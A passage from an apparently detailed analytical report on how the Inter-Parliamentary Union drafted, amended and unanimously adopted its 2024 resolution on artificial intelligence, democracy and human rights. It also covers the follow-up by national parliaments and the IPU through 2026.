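The Forum's participants had also recommended quotas for girls in science and technology studies and for women in AI governance. Instead of quotas, the resolution has Romania's milder request to promote access. IPU's *Contribución a los trabajos de la 149ª Asamblea* (2024), the background paper for the debate, cited an analysis of 133 AI systems in which about 44% showed gender bias and 25% showed both gender and racial bias. It recommended mandatory assessments of how algorithms affect equality. The committee asked parliaments to prevent such discrimination but didn't mention assessments.

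### Checking where images come from

Russia and Germany both failed to get the changes they wanted to the request for tools that help people determine the provenance of online images. Russia wanted to delete the request, while Germany wanted to add compulsory watermarking of AI-generated content to protect democratic decision-making.

Paragraph 11 mostly follows India's proposal, which asked for accessible tools to verify provenance and authenticity and added the protection of personal data. The phrase "new and existing tools" probably comes from Sweden, which proposed using methods already available. The paragraph does not make watermarking compulsory, so it puts no obligation on the companies whose systems make the images.

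The committee also narrowed the request from online images in general to AI-generated ones, as the Philippines had proposed. The narrower request fits the problem poorly, because viewers usually want to know whether an image is AI-generated in the first place, and a politician falsely accused of faking a photograph needs tools that work on real ones.

### Trade and access to technology

Russia proposed a paragraph expressing concern about unilateral sanctions on the supply of AI systems and equipment. Iran proposed criticizing technological monopolies, coercive measures and disrupted supply chains, and replacing the request for strong legal frameworks with a request that parliamentarians refrain from laws that disrupt the AI supply chain. None of these proposals made it into the resolution. China had made a similar complaint in March but didn't put it into an amendment, which may partly explain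 why both of its proposals were accepted.

Germany made a different objection to barriers, and its paragraph against the "international decoupling" of data sets and AI models became paragraph 19. The stated purpose is to prevent censorship and the walling in of individual systems, so it is aimed at governments that control information rather than those that restrict exports. A country under sanctions could still read "decoupling" as covering the restrictions it faces.

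The resolution addresses developing countries' concerns about inequality, but in general terms. Pakistan had asked for equitable access to AI technologies, and Nicaragua had tried to insert the word "transfer" in five places. The resolution instead supports access to the benefits of AI, better infrastructure and initiatives to reduce technological disparities, and contains no request for anyone to share chips, computing power or models.

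### What the committee left out

The most surprising omission is elections. The final text doesn't contain the word, and no operative paragraph deals with disinformation, although the preamble twice describes how AI spreads it. Bahrain had proposed a paragraph on legal mechanisms to protect elections from falsified information. The committee left it out, although it accepted the three Bahraini paragraphs immediately before it. Three other proposals also failed: France wanted parliaments to act against disinformation campaigns, Thailand wanted laws against political fake news, and Denmark wanted to add misinformation and disinformation to the paragraph on deepfakes.

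Some of this wording is open to reasonable objection. Bahrain called for "stringent measures" against misleading information in all forms, and a government could use such measures against its critics. But the committee could have asked for something narrower, such as labels on AI-generated campaign material or a ban on deepfakes of candidates, although nobody had proposed either.

The committee also left out France's proposal for regulatory bodies to supervise the development of AI. Finland had wanted responsible officials to supervise the AI systems that public authorities use and to make the systems' logic transparent to the public. Thailand had proposed human oversight of algorithmic decisions, as well as parliamentary bodies to scrutinize the government's algorithms. Paragraph 14 mentions "specialized bodies" but gives them no such task. This was a missed opportunity for an organization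 of legislators, whose job includes overseeing governments.

The drafters had left out extreme risks, and none of the 194 amendments mentions extinction or AI that exceeds human intelligence. In March, the United Arab Emirates had wanted mechanisms to prevent AI from overtaking people, but its only amendment was about job losses. The resolution's closest reference to extreme risks is the phrase "mitigating risks to humanity" in paragraph 1.

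The IPU went further in another text that week. Its Charter on the Ethics of Science and Technology, which the Governing Council adopted on 17 October, includes human oversight of AI and warns of humanity "being disempowered" by technological advances.

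## Adoption in October 2024 and what parliaments have done since

The Standing Committee met on 14, 15 and 16 October 2024 to finish the text. Its vice-president, A. Torosyan of Armenia, chaired the meetings. Rempel Garner introduced the draft in person, and Lugangira took part remotely. The official results mention three sittings, one fewer than the Inter-Parliamentary Union had scheduled, perhaps because the first day's two sessions counted as one.

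### How the committee finished the text

The official results don't show how the committee dealt with individual amendments, or whether it voted on any. The French delegation's report, on the Sénat's website, gives more detail. Senator Florence Blatrix Contat told the committee that France supported the spirit of the draft, including its concern that technology multinationals had too much influence in setting the rules. She and three colleagues then defended France's amendments. One of the three, Véronique Riotton, also presented the Women's Forum's amendments as its rapporteur. Canada had proposed no amendments, but Senator Salma Ataullahjan warned that AI decisions can be inaccurate and discriminatory, according to the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

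The French delegation reported that it had secured warnings in the resolution about economic inequality, biased training data, surveillance and disinformation campaigns. This somewhat overstates its influence, because the surveillance paragraph is almost entirely Thailand's and the preamble mentions disinformation without describing campaigns to destabilize societies. France has a better claim to paragraph 5, on transparency, accountability and recourse for victims. Its delegation described these as fundamental principles of the Council of Europe's AI convention, so France got some of the convention's content into the resolution even though the committee left out the convention's name.

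The committee adopted the revised text by acclamation on 16 October, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously the next day. The Assembly seems to have made no substantive changes. The adopted version, IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (2024), has the same number of paragraphs as the committee's.

The IPU's press release, *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace*, made the resolution sound more urgent than it is. It said parliaments should "swiftly develop and implement" legal frameworks. The committee had taken that urgency out, so the release may have been based on the July draft.

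At the same closing sitting, the Assembly endorsed the Geneva Declaration on science, technology and innovation, in which members promised to work to implement the AI resolution. They also welcomed the UN's Global Digital Compact by name and asked for "regulation and targeted policy" against disinformation. The committee had kept both out of the resolution's operative paragraphs. Since the same parliaments accepted both in the Declaration, the committee probably could have included them without losing anyone's support.

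### What unanimity shows

No delegation appears to have entered a reservation on the AI resolution. The published text contains no reservations, and the IPU would probably have recorded any, since it recorded those of Argentina, Palestine and Russia about the process behind the emergency resolution at the same sitting.

Delegations do object to IPU resolutions when they care enough, even though the texts are not binding, so this result was not automatic. Six months later, at the 150th Assembly in Tashkent, Iran opposed all of a resolution on a two-state solution in Palestine, and Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and Austria entered reservations. India, Iran and Russia objected to parts of another resolution, on conflict and development. The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union nevertheless described the Assembly as adopting both by consensus.

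The lack of objections to the AI text therefore shows that everyone present could tolerate it, but not that they all intended to carry it out. Russia and Iran had each wanted to delete or replace a whole request, yet neither objected to the final wording. They may have accepted it because it left them so much discretion.

It also covers only the parliaments that attended. Delegations came from 129 of the 181 members, and those from Afghanistan and Myanmar had no vote. Three of the 26 parliaments that had proposed amendments (Indonesia, Nicaragua and Pakistan) are missing from the attendance list. Nicaragua had pressed hardest for the reference to national sovereignty, and the committee took up that principle apparently without a Nicaraguan delegate present.

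### Who claimed the credit

On 22 October, the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union announced that it had "led efforts" that resulted in the resolution. The headline doesn't mention Tanzania, but the text names Lugangira as co-rapporteur and credits her and Rempel Garner with leading the work in committee. In its later report to parliament, the group more modestly called Rempel Garner "instrumental as a co-rapporteur". Canada and Tanzania both proposed the subject and supplied one drafter each, but much of the final wording came from neither country.

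The announcement also put attendance at 135 national parliaments and over 650 parliamentarians. The IPU counted 129 parliaments and 631 parliamentarians, and the French delegation also reported 129 parliaments. The Canadian figures may have been provisional, since the Canadian group used 129 in its full report.

India Education Diary's *149th Assembly of Inter-Parliamentary Union Concludes with Key Resolutions* (2024) makes a larger error by saying that the Indian member of parliament Sasmit Patra co-drafted the AI resolution. The IPU lists only Rempel Garner and Lugangira as the resolution's rapporteurs. Patra became one of the rapporteurs for the committee's next resolution, and the article may have confused the two roles. Patra may also have worked on India's amendments, but members from about two dozen parliaments could be called co-drafters on that basis.

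### A mandate for whom?

In an April 2026 motion, IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee called the resolution "a comprehensive mandate for parliaments and the IPU to act". The committee was describing its own work. The IPU can't give a national parliament a mandate in any strict sense, but it can give one to itself. Paragraphs 24 and 25 of the resolution ask the organization to seek a parliamentary voice in international AI processes and to keep working on the subject.

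A resolution can matter to national parliaments only if someone brings it home and uses it. In the IPU's 2024 survey on earlier decisions, about 62% of the parliaments asked said they had passed the Assembly's decisions on, about the same share as in 2023. Denmark's IPU group, for example, filed the AI resolution among the Danish parliament's public papers, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

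The best evidence comes from the committee's follow-up debate in Tashkent on 8 April 2025. In its concept note, *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), the IPU told delegates that the resolution calls for parliamentary oversight. But the adopted text doesn't contain the word "oversight", and the committee had rejected the proposals that came closest to it.

Nine delegations described measures in the part of the debate set aside for parliamentary action since October 2024. Few of them connected those measures to the resolution, according to the IPU's summary records.

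| Delegation | Measures described | Connection to the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Debate in parliament; digital economy law planned for 2025 | Delegate said the resolution had sparked the debate |
| Australia | Inquiry into federal agencies' use of AI | Delegate said she had applied many of its principles |
| Thailand | Committee proposals for a national AI framework | Delegate supported its principles but didn't credit it with the work |
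| Cambodia | Digital awareness program for legislators | Delegate praised it but didn't credit it with the program |
| Türkiye | AI research commission; cybersecurity law of March 2025 | None mentioned |
| Sri Lanka | Draft AI strategy; changes to online safety law | None mentioned |
| Oman | AI strategy; data protection law | None mentioned |
| India | AI models for Indian languages; technology program begun in 2018 | None mentioned |
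| Saudi Arabia | Laws and by-laws dating from 2007 and 2018 | None mentioned; older than the resolution |

Burkina Faso is the clearest case. S. Ouedraogo said that the parliamentary debate had led a minister to give assurances about AI, and that the country had drafted its digital strategy after the IPU adopted the resolution. The strategy's timing proves little about the resolution's influence, but an IPU text could plausibly prompt a parliamentary debate. Burkina Faso had a transitional parliament at the time, so this is a weak example of democratic oversight.

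Australia's case is more substantial. Linda Reynolds, the senator who had co-written the IPU's resolution on orphanage trafficking, noticed that an existing parliamentary inquiry into AI didn't cover government departments and started another through the committee that audits federal agencies. That gap was her immediate reason, but the IPU's AI resolution seems to have supplied principles for the new inquiry. The inquiry found that agencies differed in how they developed algorithms and how open they were about using them, including in programs that move payments to and from citizens. The government had not yet responded.

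Both delegates were speaking to the committee that had written the resolution, so it was natural for them to give the resolution credit. Reynolds was also unusually committed to IPU work. But six months is a short time to pass a law, so the resolution could have had effects after the debate.

### What the drafters did next

Lugangira opened the Tashkent debate by video link. She reported that 17 African countries had published AI strategies since the previous year and that 11 more were preparing them. She linked this to the African Union's continental AI strategy, which is a more likely influence than an IPU resolution. Governments, rather than parliaments, also usually write national strategies. She also described a new research network on AI policy that included Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

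Lugangira's main request was for global minimum standards, which she had already called for in March 2024. She argued that AI companies follow stricter rules in the Global North, where most of them are based, but face few comparable rules in the Global South. She cited the mining industry as evidence that such standards were possible. Deborah O'Neill of Australia, the committee's new president, replied that developing them could be challenging.

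Rempel Garner wasn't in Tashkent. Canada sent five senators and no members of the House of Commons, where she sits. One of the senators, Pierre Dalphond, chaired the part of the debate on parliaments' own use of AI. Andy Williamson, a researcher at the IPU, told delegates about a parliament where most members had confidently denied using AI tools, but web traffic showed that they were using them. They hadn't recognized the tools as AI, which supports the case for the training that the resolution recommends.

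Speakers also returned to matters the committee had left out. One from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, urged countries to ratify the Council of Europe convention. P.A. Aguirre of Ecuador described sexist deepfakes of a presidential candidate during the campaign then under way, and said the electoral authority lacked the money and technology to stop them. The resolution covers such images but not elections. G. Chakor of the Netherlands suggested an intergovernmental pact on deepfakes, which Dalphond saw as a continuation of the resolution.

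### The IPU's own follow-up

Lugangira had asked for AI to be a permanent item at every Assembly and every sitting of the committee. The committee didn't take it up at the next Assembly, in October 2025, according to the contents of IPU's *151st Assembly Summary Records of the Proceedings*.

The following month, about 200 legislators, parliamentary staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur for a conference on responsible AI, organized by the IPU with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme. The members of parliament expressed deep concern about AI's unchecked development and issued a declaration calling for international cooperation, according to the IPU's British group (BGIPU) in *At joint IPU/CPA/UNDP Conference in Malaysia global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). Participants also discussed practical uses of AI. The Parliament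 of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* records Senator Enoch Wambua suggesting AI summaries of committee reports and virtual assistants to answer the public's questions. An online reading list, *AI policy resources*, apparently made for the conference, includes the 2024 resolution. This suggests that the organizers used the resolution as a reference, but it doesn't show that any parliament legislated because of it.

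The committee returned to AI in Istanbul on 18 April 2026 with the motion in which it calls the resolution a mandate. Such a motion is a decision of the committee alone, so it carries less weight than a resolution of the full Assembly. The committee again said the risks required "urgent" engagement, 18 months after removing that word from the request to review existing laws.

The IPU had also planned to publish a list of parliamentary actions on AI policy, according to a Spanish-language concept note (IPU, 2024). Such a list could show how active parliaments are, but the number of entries wouldn't measure the resolution's influence, because parliaments have had many other reasons to act since 2024, including the EU AI Act, the African Union's strategy and the spread of AI itself.

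Later events match the resolution most clearly at the international level. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) describes parliamentary events that the IPU and its two partner organizations from Kuala Lumpur held in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had asked the IPU for something close to this in paragraph 24. The IPU might have done it anyway, since the drafters had asked the UN for such a role before they wrote the resolution.
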